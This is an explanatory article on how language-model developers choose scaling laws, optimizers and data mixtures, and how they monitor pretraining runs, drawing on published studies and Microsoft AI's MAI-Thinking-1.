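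The original fit went wrong because Hoffmann's team averaged the errors over all the runs instead of adding them up. One of the lead authors later confirmed that this made the search program stop too early. The early stop also explains why the paper gave a range of only 0.454 to 0.455 for a. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would have taken about 600,000 training runs. They estimated that the 80% range was about 0.05 wide, and *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) reports a similar width from a fresh reading of the published chart.

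Hoffmann and colleagues' faulty formula implied a ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, but the error didn't affect Chinchilla. They trained it at about 20, the ratio that their two other methods of estimating the best model size had given. The corrected formula also gives about 20.

### How small details changed the advice

The Chinchilla paper had itself overturned earlier advice. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had put the exponent a at 0.88, which meant that a team with 1,000 times the budget should train a model more than 400 times larger on barely more than twice the data. Their law influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models, which had too many parameters for the amount of text they were trained on.

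In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), Porian, Wortsman and colleagues investigated why the two teams disagreed. They reproduced the older result and then changed one thing at a time, over more than 900 training runs. The table gives their exponents for one dataset and how much each implies model size should grow when computation increases 1,000 times.

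| Setup | Exponent a | Model size |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's method, reproduced | 0.835 | 320× |
| Count the computation in the last layer | 0.706 | 131× |
| Shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.602 | 64× |
| Match the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.571 | 52× |
| Tune the optimizer for each size, with no decay | 0.497 | 31× |

Kaplan and colleagues left the last layer out of their count of computation, which makes a difference of about 10% for the largest models in the reproduction but about 90% for the smallest. Their warm-up lasted 1.6 billion tokens, longer than an entire efficient run for some small models. With a batch of half a million tokens, small models finished in a few hundred steps, probably too few to train well.

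All three choices distorted the results most for small models, which changed the slope of the fitted line. Hoffmann and colleagues had suspected the learning-rate decay, but it turned out to matter little. Kaplan's team hid none of this, and had even noticed the batch-size problem and tried to correct for it. But readers had no way to tell which of the many choices in the paper affected the conclusion.

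Papers often leave these choices out. For *(Mis)Fitting*, Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling laws. Only 28 described how they fitted the curve, 19 supplied the analysis code, and 17 supplied the scores or the models. Following the survey's checklist of what to report would make this knowledge explicit with little effort. They add that no known procedure guarantees a good fit.

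### Is the new method better, or only better tuned?

Teams also have to decide from small experiments whether to include a new idea in the large run. Many papers have reported optimizers that reach the same loss as AdamW in half the time. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tested ten alternatives against AdamW and tuned each one separately. None was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, and the speedup of the best ones shrank to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters.

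Much of the earlier advantage over AdamW had come from weak baselines. Several papers had trained AdamW with a learning rate from the GPT-3 recipe that was too low for their small models, and raising that alone made AdamW up to twice as fast. Using the same settings for every optimizer does not make a comparison fair either, because AdamW worked best with a weight decay of about 0.1, while Lion, a related optimizer, needed about 0.6.

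The developers of the Sophia optimizer found the best learning rate for their AdamW baseline but still got a misleading result. Their code did not fully shuffle the training data, which made that best rate much lower than it would otherwise have been. With shuffled data and a higher rate for AdamW, Wen and colleagues found no significant speedup from Sophia on models below half a billion parameters.

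Microsoft AI's ladder of models is a way of making such comparisons routine. Everything about a model on the ladder follows from its number of layers, which is always a multiple of six. The width, for instance, is the number of layers times 256/3, so the 12-layer model has a width of 1,024 and the 78-layer model 6,656. The team trains the current design at several sizes and fits a curve to the results,

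L = A × C^−α + E

where C is the cost of training. For a new design that reaches loss L′ at cost C′, the efficiency gain is the cost at which this curve reaches L′, divided by C′. The team repeats the test at several sizes, because many improvements fade as models grow. Accepted changes become part of the next baseline.

A small improvement in loss can mean a large efficiency gain. In an invented example, α is 0.15 and the old design's loss is 0.600 above E. A new design whose loss is 0.577 above E with the same compute has an efficiency gain of (0.600 / 0.577)^(1/0.15), or about 1.3. For the same reason, a slightly undertuned baseline can make a worthless idea appear to give a large efficiency gain.

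Teams do not always choose the setting with the largest measured gain. When Microsoft AI increased the number of experts per layer from 256, the weighted gain was about 1.19 with 512 experts and 1.35 with 1,024. It chose 512 as a compromise between quality and the cost of training and running the model.

### What still takes judgment

Teams must still choose which models to train to fit the formulas. Very small models take little compute but can skew the fit, as they did in Kaplan's case. When Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer refitted their own data using only the models up to about 100 million parameters, the recommended ratio of data to parameters shifted sharply. The range of ratios in the training runs can also determine the result. Fitting only runs below 18 tokens per parameter gave a recommended ratio below 18 for large budgets, and fitting only runs above 22 gave one above 22.

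Microsoft AI tests most architecture changes at 100 to 200 tokens per active parameter, but it trained MAI-Thinking-1 at about 860. How options rank can change over such a range. In the optimizer study, Muon was the best choice when data was modest relative to model size, but two other optimizers did better when there was much more data.

Teams also have to decide which results to leave out. Besiroglu and colleagues dropped five of their 245 points, all from runs that had very little data for their size. Their losses were up to 70% higher than those of other runs with similar budgets, and nobody knows why. Leaving them out is defensible, since no one would train a real model that way, but they are also the points that the formula fits worst. Other teams have dropped their smallest models or the early part of each run. Most of the surveyed papers that gave a number used fewer than 50 points,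 so a few exclusions can change the fit a great deal.

The hardest part is knowing when to distrust a line that fits well. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to four sets of published training runs in the usual way, then searched for other values of the formula's five constants that fitted at least as well. They extended the curves to 300 times the largest compute budget in the data. For the same loss, the most pessimistic curve implied 14 to 146 times as much computation as the most optimistic one, depending on the dataset.

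Some of that spread arose because the usual search method missed the best fit by between 2% and 180%. But on one artificial dataset, two curves both within 1% of the best possible fit still differed 75-fold. Mlodozeniec and Frei provide a program that finds the full range of near-best curves, so a team no longer needs experience to see that its data are consistent with more than one answer.

But the program is limited to curves of the chosen form, so it cannot predict a change that appears only at scale, such as the reversal between Microsoft AI's two data mixtures.

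## How do teams decide what data to train on, and in what proportions?

A developer with hundreds of text sources has to give each one a weight, which is its share of the training tokens. The weights add up to one, so more code means less of something else. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes the task as a nested search for the weights that give a trained model the lowest loss on some evaluation text. To score one set of weights exactly, a team would have to train the full model on that mixture.

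Usually no mixture is best at everything. Microsoft AI trained 183 small models on 61 mixtures of web pages, code and other text. Among the best mixtures, lower loss on code came with higher loss on web pages. Someone therefore has to decide how much each ability matters before the search for a mixture can start.

The easiest approach is a fixed rule, which needs no extra compute. Proportional sampling weights each source by its size, and uniform sampling weights them all equally. Temperature sampling falls in between. It raises each source's share to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one, so with T = 2, a 90/10 split becomes 75/25. Chen, Miao and colleagues still count the first two rules as strong baselines, although none of the three accounts for what a model learns from each source.

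### Using small models to choose the weights

DoReMi, a method from 2023, trains two small models. One trains on default proportions and serves as a reference. While the other trains, the program compares the two models' losses on each source. The difference is the excess loss. A high loss alone may only mean that the text is hard to predict, but a high excess loss suggests there is still something to learn. The program shifts weight towards the sources where it is highest:

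new weight ∝ old weight × e^(step size × excess loss)

If two sources start with equal weights and have excess losses of 0.3 and 0.1, a step size of 1 raises the first source's weight from 50% to 55%. Each source's average weight over the run becomes its share of the large model's training data. This method takes only two small runs, but the team has no way to specify that code matters more than poetry.

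RegMix, which followed, instead draws several hundred fixed mixtures at random, trains a tiny model on each, and fits decision trees that predict the loss from the mixture's proportions. It then uses the trees to predict the loss for many new mixtures and picks the one with the lowest predicted loss. The original version used 512 runs for 17 sources. The method assumes that mixtures rank in the same order for tiny models as for large ones.

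Small models can be too small to predict which data mixtures will work best for large ones. In *Olmix*, a study from Ai2, Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) trained small models and billion-parameter models on the same mixtures and compared the resulting rankings. When the small models had at least 15 million parameters, their rankings had a correlation above 0.89 with those from the large models. With 1 million parameters, the size that RegMix recommended, the correlation was only 0.73. The Ai2 team then checked RegMix's public code and found that its "1 million" model had closer to 15 million parameters. Someone who followed only the published description would have had worse results than someone who used the code, without knowing why.

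Data mixing laws replace the decision trees with a formula that needs fewer runs, 20 for seven sources in the original work. For each kind of evaluation text,

loss = c + e^(a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ + …)

where h₁, h₂ and so on are the weights, and the fit supplies c and the a's. In an invented example with two sources, c is 0.8, web text has a coefficient of 0.4 and code has −0.6. Raising code from 10% to 50% of the mixture lowers the loss on code from 2.15 to 1.70. Raising it to 90% lowers it only to 1.41, so the second increase helps less than the first.

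Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, put the weights into the scaling law for model size N and training tokens D:

L = E + 1 / (C₁h₁^γ₁ + C₂h₂^γ₂ + …) + A / N^α + B / D^β

The second term shrinks as useful sources are given more weight. In this version, the best mixture is the same at every scale. In a longer version, A and B also depend on the source weights, so the best mixture can change as the model grows.

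The Apple-led team fitted the formulas to 160 runs on seven sources, using models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. These runs took four times as much computation as the 7-billion-parameter model the team then trained as a test, but only about 0.4% as much as pretraining MAI-Thinking-1. The team later found that 10 to 20 mixtures were enough to fit the formulas. On a standard collection of language tests, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 53 with equal weights, 52 with proportional weights, and 56 or 58 with the predicted weights, depending on the goal.

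Olmix, which Ai2 used for its Olmo 3 models, combines the best parts of earlier methods:

1. For m sources, train at least 3 × (m + 1) models with 30 million parameters, each on a different mixture.
2. Fit a separate data mixing law for each of 52 tests.
3. Find the mixture with the best predicted average, subject to a limit on how often any source may repeat and a penalty for moving far from proportional weights.

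The method includes the penalty because the predictions are imperfect. When the team chose the mixture with the best predicted score, without a penalty, the larger model did worse than with a moderate penalty. For 24 sources, the method needs 75 small runs, which together take about 7% of the computation used to train the billion-parameter test model.

Real projects also keep adding and revising sources. Over five such updates, ending with 64 sources, the team kept the old ratios among unchanged sources and recalculated only the rest. This needed 74% fewer small runs than recalculating everything each time. The final model scored 11.6% better than one trained with proportional weights, and achieved 95% of the gain from full recalculation.

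Most of these gains are over default proportions rather than a mixture that experienced people had tuned. Shukor and colleagues made one comparison with this harder baseline, for models that handle images and text. Their predicted mixtures beat those from earlier projects, which people had chosen by trial and error.

There is also no agreed best formula. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that its own formula beat four earlier ones, including RegMix and Apple's. Chen, Murray and colleagues suggest that one reason so many papers find their own formula best is that the ranking depends on how many runs a team can do. One formula predicted best from 25 runs, whereas RegMix's decision trees needed more than 118 to fit well.

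### Why a short test can favour the wrong mixture

Suppose a team has 50 billion tokens of good textbooks and gives them a weight of 10%. The number of passes over a source is

passes = weight × total training tokens / tokens in the source

In a test run of 100 billion tokens, the model reads 10 billion tokens of textbooks, or 0.2 passes through the 50 billion available. In a full run of 15 trillion tokens with the same mix, it reads 1.5 trillion, or 30 passes. The test therefore measures the value of fresh textbook data, even though most of the textbook tokens in the full run are repeats.

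Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, estimated what repeated text is worth from more than 2,000 runs. In their formula,

value in fresh tokens = tokens in the source × [1 + r₁ × (1 − e^(−(passes − 1) / r₁))]

where r₁ controls how quickly repeats lose value. If r₁ were 10, eight passes would be worth about six fresh ones, and 30 passes only a little over ten. The 1.5 trillion tokens of textbooks would then teach about as much as 520 billion fresh ones.

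The fix is to shrink the sources along with the test. The test in this example is 1/150 as long as the real run, so the team keeps 1/150 of the textbooks, about 333 million tokens, and the model again sees each token 30 times.

In *Repetition Mismatch*, Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026) tried this with a small set of high-quality Wikipedia articles and a large web crawl. They trained a model with 1.17 billion parameters for a sixteenth of the target length to find the best mixture. With the sources left at full size, the short test overestimated the best share of Wikipedia by 85 percentage points. Shrinking the sources reduced the error to 10 points.

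Extrapolating from a trend can also correct the error. When the team extrapolated from two short tests of different lengths, with no shrinking, the error was 9 points, though the tests used 19% of the target tokens instead of about 6%. For the smallest model, with 30 million parameters, a single test did worse with the remedy than without it.

Teams still rely partly on judgment to decide how many times to repeat data. An older rule of thumb allows about four passes, but it comes from training on a single source. Sedova and colleagues found that a model could make 15 to 20 passes over a scarce source in a mixture, because fresh text from the other source kept it learning. They tested models of up to 805 million parameters, and larger models overfit sooner. Microsoft AI set a limit of eight passes. Counting passes also misses near-duplicates within a source, which the company suspects caused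 the reversal between its science-heavy and code-heavy mixtures.

### How often small models pick the right data

Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, measured how far teams can trust such tests. They trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to a billion parameters, on each of 25 data recipes that differed in sources, filtering and removal of duplicates. They used three random seeds for each combination, which made 1,050 models and took about 820,000 GPU-hours. Every model had a budget of 100 tokens per parameter, though the team stopped most of the repeat runs early.

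They then checked, for every pair of recipes, whether the one that scored better at a small size also scored better at a billion parameters, averaged over ten benchmarks. Comparisons using models with 150 million parameters were right about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. A run at that size takes about 2% as much computation as one at a billion parameters, so this is an efficient way to discard poor recipes. But 25 recipes make 300 pairs, so about 60 of the comparisons were wrong. Some of the recipes in those pairs may have been nearly equal, since scores also varied between seeds.

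Ranking recipes at one model size cannot show that one will overtake another at a larger size. Scaling laws fitted to several sizes could in principle predict this, but none of the eight versions the team tried led to better decisions than ranking at one size with the same amount of compute.

The choice of metric for the small models also matters. On two coding benchmarks, the models solved too few problems for their scores to predict anything. When the team instead measured the probability the models assigned to the correct answer, the predictions were right about 80% of the time. This change did not help on two mathematics benchmarks. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) also notes that tiny test runs become inaccurate for mathematics and code because the models have had too little training.

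The 80% figure applies to a roughly sevenfold increase in model size and to runs of at most 100 billion tokens. A frontier developer has to extrapolate much further and repeats its data sources more often.

### How Microsoft AI chose its mixture

For MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft AI first trained several thousand models with 760 million to 4 billion active parameters and looked at which data sources were associated with lower loss on each evaluation. On graduate-level physics, for example, PDFs and web pages on mathematics and science helped, general web text made little difference, and more code did not help.

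The team then grouped its sources into about ten categories and alternated between two searches. A local search changed the weights within one category, such as the balance between code files and records of code changes, and held everything else fixed. A global search changed each category's share of the mixture and kept the make-up of each category fixed. After several rounds, the team trained the most promising mixtures with about 2.8 times as much computation and chose the best. In tests on its ladder of models, the team also shrank the sources to imitate how data would repeat in the full run.

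The last column below shows what share each category would have had under proportional sampling.

| Category | Available tokens (trillions) | Tokens used (trillions) | Passes | Share of mixture | Proportional share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 7.4 | 16.4 | 2.22 | 54.6% | 25% |
| Science and technology | 2.2 | 4.7 | 2.17 | 15.8% | 8% |
| Mathematics | 0.3 | 1.6 | 5.28 | 5.4% | 1% |
| Books and journals | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.65 | 3.1% | 2% |
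| Other PDFs | 2.7 | 1.4 | 0.53 | 4.7% | 9% |
| Other web text | 8.1 | 4.5 | 0.55 | 14.9% | 28% |
| Other multilingual text | 8.1 | 0.5 | 0.06 | 1.6% | 28% |

The mixture reflects the goals people set. Coding counted for half of the score the search optimized, science and mathematics for 17.5% each, and multilingual text for 5%. A team that cared more about Swahili could have run the same search and ended up with a very different mixture.

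In mid-training, the company raised the combined share of science and mathematics from 21% to 35%, kept code at 55% and left 10% for everything else. It did this to prepare the model for reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. It added no new sources but filtered the existing ones more strictly. For instance, it kept PDFs that contained analysis and dropped those that only stated facts.

The team also set lower repetition limits for sources the model seemed to have memorised. To find these sources, it compared two late checkpoints and measured how much of the improvement on each source came from tokens the later checkpoint predicted with more than 99% confidence.

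### Which decisions people still make

Software already does much of the work of judging data quality. Microsoft AI sorts documents with trained classifiers and language models, while people label examples, check what the filters remove and write special extraction programs for valuable sites. Some of what they learn is hard to guess in advance. For example, the company's models did better with Wikipedia's raw markup than with cleaned text, although the markup is about three times as long.

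How strictly to filter for quality also depends on the length of the run. When Sedova and colleagues filtered web pages by quality, the top 5% gave the best results in short runs, but the top 10% did better after about 5 billion tokens because training had by then repeated the smaller set too many times.

Researchers have begun to use AI agents to search for such rules. In *AutoData*, Meng, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) had agents write programs that choose about 2.6% of a large web collection. To score each selection, they trained a small model on a sample of it in four runs, each taking about ten minutes on one GPU. The agent saw the score and tried again, up to 200 times. One program used the sort of rule an experienced data engineer might apply by instinct. It favoured text that was easy to predict, but gave predictability less weight when the text was repetitive, which kept it from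 filling the selection with boilerplate.

The gains were small. At 1.3 billion parameters, neither of the two best programs beat random selection on loss. One of them scored 0.273 on a set of benchmarks, compared with 0.261 for random selection, but that gap was about the size of the variation between its three runs. However, the collection had already been carefully filtered, and the human-designed methods in the comparison, including RegMix, did worse than random selection on both measures at that size.

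*Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (Kang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a similar mix of strengths and weaknesses in general coding agents that picked training examples for a model that answers questions about images. Within ten attempts, the best agent slightly outperformed two published methods. But when the agents chose their own approach, they mostly adjusted the proportions of an early idea. They explored more widely and got better results when the instructions required them to adapt a published method at every attempt. Automating quality judgments has therefore partly worked, in cases where a small model can provide a quick score.

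Choosing the evaluations that stand for the goal is different because it partly means deciding what the model is for. No experiment can settle whether a company should care more about code or Swahili. The other part is the factual question of which low-compute measurements predict a useful finished model. In the Apple-led study, mixture weights chosen to lower the loss on a small set of high-quality instructions led to a score of 37 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 32 for weights chosen to lower the average loss on the training sources. Microsoft AI considers finding the most predictive measurements an open problem. Putting every candidate mixture through the later stages of training would take too much compute, so automating the choice of measurements has hardly been tested.

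Teams have also tried to automate when the mixture changes. In *Data Mixing Agent*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 2.1 million parameters to adjust the mixture while existing models learned mathematics. The network learned from records of 384 small training runs whose mixtures had changed at random. When it guided the training of three models with 3 billion parameters each, their average scores on general and mathematics tests were 1.7 to 3.0 points higher than with a fixed mixture from RegMix, and training took slightly less computation. *RegMix-D* (2026) proposes a method that requires less computation and uses the whole loss curve of each small run, not just the final loss, to plan a schedule in advance or adjust it during training. These methods have worked on small models. MAI-Thinking-1's developers, by contrast, changed its mixture at a stage boundary they had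 planned.

This kind of search is least suited to deciding what to exclude. A program can learn to give useless text a weight of zero, but the loss does not measure whether a company has the right to use a book. Microsoft AI leaves out sites whose owners have opted out of crawling, sites on a US government list of notorious piracy markets, and private customer data it has no permission to use. It also removes copies of public benchmarks, even though keeping them would raise its scores. Software applies these rules, and the company admits that its filters for leaked benchmarks are imperfect. A search based only on lowering the loss might put much of this material back.

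## How can a team tell whether a training run is going well?

Once a team has settled on the settings and the data, it starts the run and monitors it for weeks. MAI-Thinking-1 took a step about every seven seconds on 8,192 chips, so a fault unnoticed for eight hours could have spoiled some 4,000 steps and wasted about 65,000 chip-hours. Developers now use AI agents for some of the monitoring, but the agents track much the same curves as people do.

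### What a healthy run looks like

An untrained model assigns nearly equal probability to every token in its vocabulary. If the vocabulary has 200,000 tokens, the loss should start near ln 200,000, or about 12.2. The loss falls steeply while the model learns which words are common and which tend to follow each other, then more and more slowly.

The learning-rate schedule shapes the rest of the loss curve. A high rate holds the loss up because the parameters bounce around a good solution instead of settling into it. If the team lowers the rate gradually over the whole run, the loss declines smoothly to the end. If it holds the rate constant and lowers it only in the last stretch, the loss can look almost flat for weeks and then drop quickly. A newcomer might mistake that plateau for a stalled run. For the same reason, a team can't fairly compare two half-finished runs with different schedules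 by loss alone.

Training loss is a good guide as long as the text is new to the model. When text repeats, as with the mathematics that MAI-Thinking-1 was trained on about five times, some of the drop in loss may come from memorising. Teams therefore also measure held-out loss, which is the loss on text kept out of training. If training loss keeps falling while held-out loss levels off or rises, the model is probably memorising.

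Engineers also track what happens inside the model. The gradient norm is the overall size of the gradient,

gradient norm = √(g₁² + g₂² + …)

with one term for each parameter. It is usually large and erratic at first and then settles. Most teams clip it. With a limit of 1, for example, the software divides a gradient with a norm of 5 by 5 before using it. Clipping limits the damage from one strange batch but does not stop a slow drift over thousands of steps. To catch a drift, teams watch the activations, the values that layers pass to one another, which can grow for a long time while the loss still looks normal.

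Throughput, the number of tokens processed per second, affects the cost of the run more than the quality of the model. A step ends only when the slowest chip has finished, so one overheating chip can delay thousands of others. Benchmark scores become useful later in the run, because a barely trained model scores about 25% on four-choice questions, the same as random guessing.

### From rewinding runs to preventing spikes

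In 2022 Meta released OPT-175B, a model with 175 billion parameters, along with the logbook its engineers had kept while training it on 992 chips. Over about two months, hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts, and the team swapped out more than 100 machines. The loss also diverged several times, meaning it shot up and did not come back down.

When the loss diverged, the engineers training OPT usually returned to an earlier checkpoint and continued with a lower learning rate, but choosing the checkpoint was difficult. OPT used 16-bit arithmetic, which rounds very small gradients to zero, so the software multiplied the loss by a scaling factor and cut that factor whenever a number grew too large to store. The engineers noticed that this factor collapsed towards zero and the activations in the last layer surged when the loss diverged, so they learned to restart from a point where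 the factor was still at least 1 and after which the activations shrank. They also tightened the gradient clipping from 1.0 to 0.3. They tried switching to a simpler optimizer mid-run, but training stalled. Much of this was trial and error, though Meta was able to write down the rule for picking a checkpoint in a few lines.

Google had similar trouble with PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model it described in the same year. The loss spiked about 20 times at irregular intervals, even though the team clipped the gradients and had seen no such spikes in smaller versions. Each time, the team restarted from a checkpoint about 100 steps before the spike and skipped 200 to 500 batches of data, and the spike did not return.

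To check whether bad data in those batches was the cause, the team trained on the same batches from a different, earlier checkpoint and saw no spike. Apparently a spike occurred only when the model trained on particular batches while in a particular state. The Google team documented its fix without being able to fully explain it, and said that the cost of training had kept it from finding a more principled one.

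Spikes became easier to study once researchers could produce them in small models. In *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (2023), Wortsman, Liu and colleagues found that small models trained at high learning rates develop two of the instabilities seen in large ones, and that the remedies used in large models also work in small ones.

One of the two is runaway growth in attention scores. To decide how much information one token should take from another, the model multiplies a query vector from the first with a key vector from the second:

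score = (query · key) / √d

where d is the length of the vectors. When scores reach the hundreds, nearly all the attention can go to a single token, and a small change in the weights can abruptly change which one.

The Chinese company Moonshot met this problem while preparing Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters that it released in 2025. It used a version of Muon, one of the optimizers that Wen and colleagues had compared with AdamW. In a medium-sized test with ordinary Muon, the largest attention scores passed 1,000. Moonshot's engineers added a step called QK-Clip. After each update, the software finds the largest score S in each attention head, one of several attention calculations that a layer runs in parallel. If S is above 100, it multiplies that head's query weights and key weights by

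√(100 / S)

For a score of 400, it halves both sets of weights, which brings the score back to 100. (Kimi K2's heads share part of the key, so the model needed a slightly modified version.)

Kimi K2 then trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike. Its largest attention scores climbed quickly to the limit of 100 and dropped below it after about 30% of the run. Moonshot did not train the full model without the clip, so nobody knows how many spikes it prevented, but the test run gives good reason to think it helped. Limiting attention scores would not prevent spikes with other causes, such as the early ones in MAI-Thinking-1, which came from the router.

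### Checking a large run against smaller ones

A run with no spikes can still be going slightly wrong, with a smooth loss curve that ends too high. To notice this in time, a team has to know what the loss should be at each point. Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, found a way to use small models as the guide. They rescaled each loss curve as

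normalised loss at x = (L(x) − E) / (L(1) − E)

where x is the fraction of the run completed and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data.

In an invented example, E is 1.6. A small model's loss is 2.74 halfway through its run and 2.60 at the end, and a larger model's is 2.17 and 2.10. Subtracting E from each loss and dividing the halfway result by the final one gives both models a normalised loss of 1.14 at the halfway point. Qiu and colleagues found that the normalised curves nearly coincided over the whole run when they trained each model for the length that made best use of its computation, and they call this collapse.

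Scaling laws suggest why, at least when the learning rate is constant. In the notation of the Chinchilla formula, a model trained for the best length has a data term, B / D^β, that is always the same multiple r of its size term, A / N^α, with r = α / β. After a fraction x of the run, the data term is x^−β times its final value. Dividing by the final loss above E makes the model size cancel out:

normalised loss at x = (r × x^−β + 1) / (r + 1)

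With Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected constants, r is 0.95, and the value at the halfway point is 1.14 for a model of any size.

Decaying the learning rate changes the shape of the curve in a way that depends on the schedule, but it makes the curves of different model sizes match even more closely. For up to the last half of training, the normalised curves of different models varied less than the loss of one model did when the team retrained it with different random seeds. The variation can be this small because a run whose loss is high by chance midway through training tends to finish with a high loss too, so dividing by the final loss cancels much of the randomness.

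The curves no longer collapse when a team scales its settings badly. In one test, Qiu and colleagues kept the learning rate constant across widths instead of using muP. The normalised curves separated even among small models whose final losses were almost the same. In another, they increased the training length too quickly with model size, and the curves separated although the final losses got only slightly worse. A team could therefore catch a scaling mistake before it becomes expensive.

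These experiments used small transformers, with about 10 million to 80 million parameters, that learned to predict chess moves or computer-generated images. *Scaling with Collapse* (2025), from the chip company Cerebras, extends the result to families of language models in which width, depth, learning rate, batch size and weight decay all change together. The curves collapsed when the settings suited the amount of data.

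The number of training tokens per parameter and AdamW's timescale, as a fraction of the run, both had to stay fixed across the family. The curves of Meta's Llama 2 models do not collapse, partly because Meta trained them all on 2 trillion tokens, which gave the smallest about 290 tokens per parameter and the largest about 29. AdamW's timescale is the number of steps for which an update goes on affecting the weights before weight decay erases it, roughly 1 / (learning rate × weight decay). With a learning rate of 0.0002 and a weight decay of 0.1, that is 50,000 steps, or a quarter of a 200,000-step run. Cerebras kept that fraction at its best value for the chosen number of tokens per parameter, and the curves of its Celerity models did collapse.

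Cerebras proposes using departures from the shared curve as an early warning of trouble in a large run. To normalise the curve of an unfinished run, the team has to predict its final loss. A wrong prediction makes the whole normalised curve too high or too low by the same factor, but a fault that begins partway through makes the curve bend away from the expected line at that point. Engineers can start looking for the cause there.

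### When a three-point gain may mean nothing

Benchmark scores are closer than loss to what users care about, but they are noisier. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

A score of 50% on 500 questions has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points. Suppose the next checkpoint scores 53%. If the two checkpoints had answered separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference would be √2 times larger, about 3.2 points, so a 3-point gap could easily be chance.

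Checkpoints normally answer the same questions, so a team can compare them more precisely by counting only the questions that one gets right and the other gets wrong. On a 500-question test, a gap of 3 points is 15 questions. If the new checkpoint gained 60 correct answers and lost 45, the standard error of the gap is about √105 / 500, or 2 points, and the improvement is still doubtful. If it gained 20 and lost 5, the standard error is only about 1 point, and the improvement is probably real for questions of this kind. A team that stores only the two percentages cannot tell these cases apart.

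Scores also jump from one checkpoint to the next because each batch moves the model in a slightly different direction. When Microsoft AI tracked MAI-Thinking-1 on mathematics and coding tests during reinforcement learning, it averaged each score over three adjacent checkpoints to reduce these jumps. Averaging does not correct for a benchmark whose questions are too few or unrepresentative.

*Signal and Noise* (2025), a study from Ai2, compares the signal and noise of 30 benchmarks, using 375 models with 60 million to 32 billion parameters. Signal is how widely a benchmark separates better models from worse ones, and noise is how much a model's score varies between nearby training steps. A benchmark with a 6-point spread between models and half a point of noise can be much more useful than one with a 20-point spread and 10 points of noise. Benchmarks with a higher signal-to-noise ratio were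 more reliable for choosing between options in small experiments, and those with less noise gave more accurate scaling-law predictions.

Ai2 tested three remedies. Averaging over checkpoints helped consistently. Dropping the noisiest parts of a large benchmark made the total score more reliable, even though fewer questions remained. Ai2 also tried replacing the share of correct answers with a continuous measure, much as Magnusson and colleagues did for their coding benchmarks. All three remedies are simple, and a team can adopt them without having watched many runs.

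### What OpenAI's loss record reveals

Loss can also help a company compare models trained years apart. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), released the company's previously unpublished record of log-perplexity, another name for average loss per token. He regards pretraining as learning to compress text. A token to which the model gave probability p takes about −log₂ p bits to store, so better prediction makes the file smaller. Pachocki acknowledged that the figures would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood, but thought it more urgent to develop shared safety measures.

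The test set is a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. Public text makes a poor test because the training data may contain copies of it, and a model that has memorised a passage predicts it very well. According to Weights & Biases, which makes software for tracking training runs, OpenAI uses internal code because it can keep that code out of training. But this test measures only how well a model predicts one company's code, whereas Microsoft AI followed nearly 40 sets of text.

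METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, fitted a trend to the loss record, which covers 13 models that OpenAI has trained since GPT-3.5. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) left an internal OpenAI model out of the fit in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The ratio ranges from about four to ten depending on how METR fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Even a fourfold increase in speed is surprising, because under a scaling law each tenfold increase in computation lowers the loss by less than the one before.

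One explanation for the sharp bend in OpenAI's loss curve is that the company was catching up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research at once. Consistent with this, Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, except in the larger GPT-4.5. Anthropic has since published its own curve. Techkoll reports that METR sees loss falling faster there in 2026 too, but the change is less distinct, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept improving in earlier years. Catching up may explain much of the bend at OpenAI, but perhaps not all of the recent speed.

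The chart also plots loss against time. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see loss plotted against training compute, which would help separate better methods from bigger runs.

Some of the bend could come from the measurement. OpenAI has said the test set is small. It also changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Mowshowitz notes a concern that the chart may not correct for this. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary and tends to use fewer tokens for the same text, so each token is harder to predict. Without a correction, the chart would understate progress around 2024 and make the later fall look more sudden.

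Tokenizers also complicate comparisons between companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. In an invented example, one model splits a file into 1,000 tokens with an average loss of 0.90, and another splits it into 1,300 with an average of 0.70. The second model's average is much lower, but its total loss over the file is slightly higher, at 910 against 900. Dividing the total by the number of characters makes the losses comparable, provided that both companies test on the same text.

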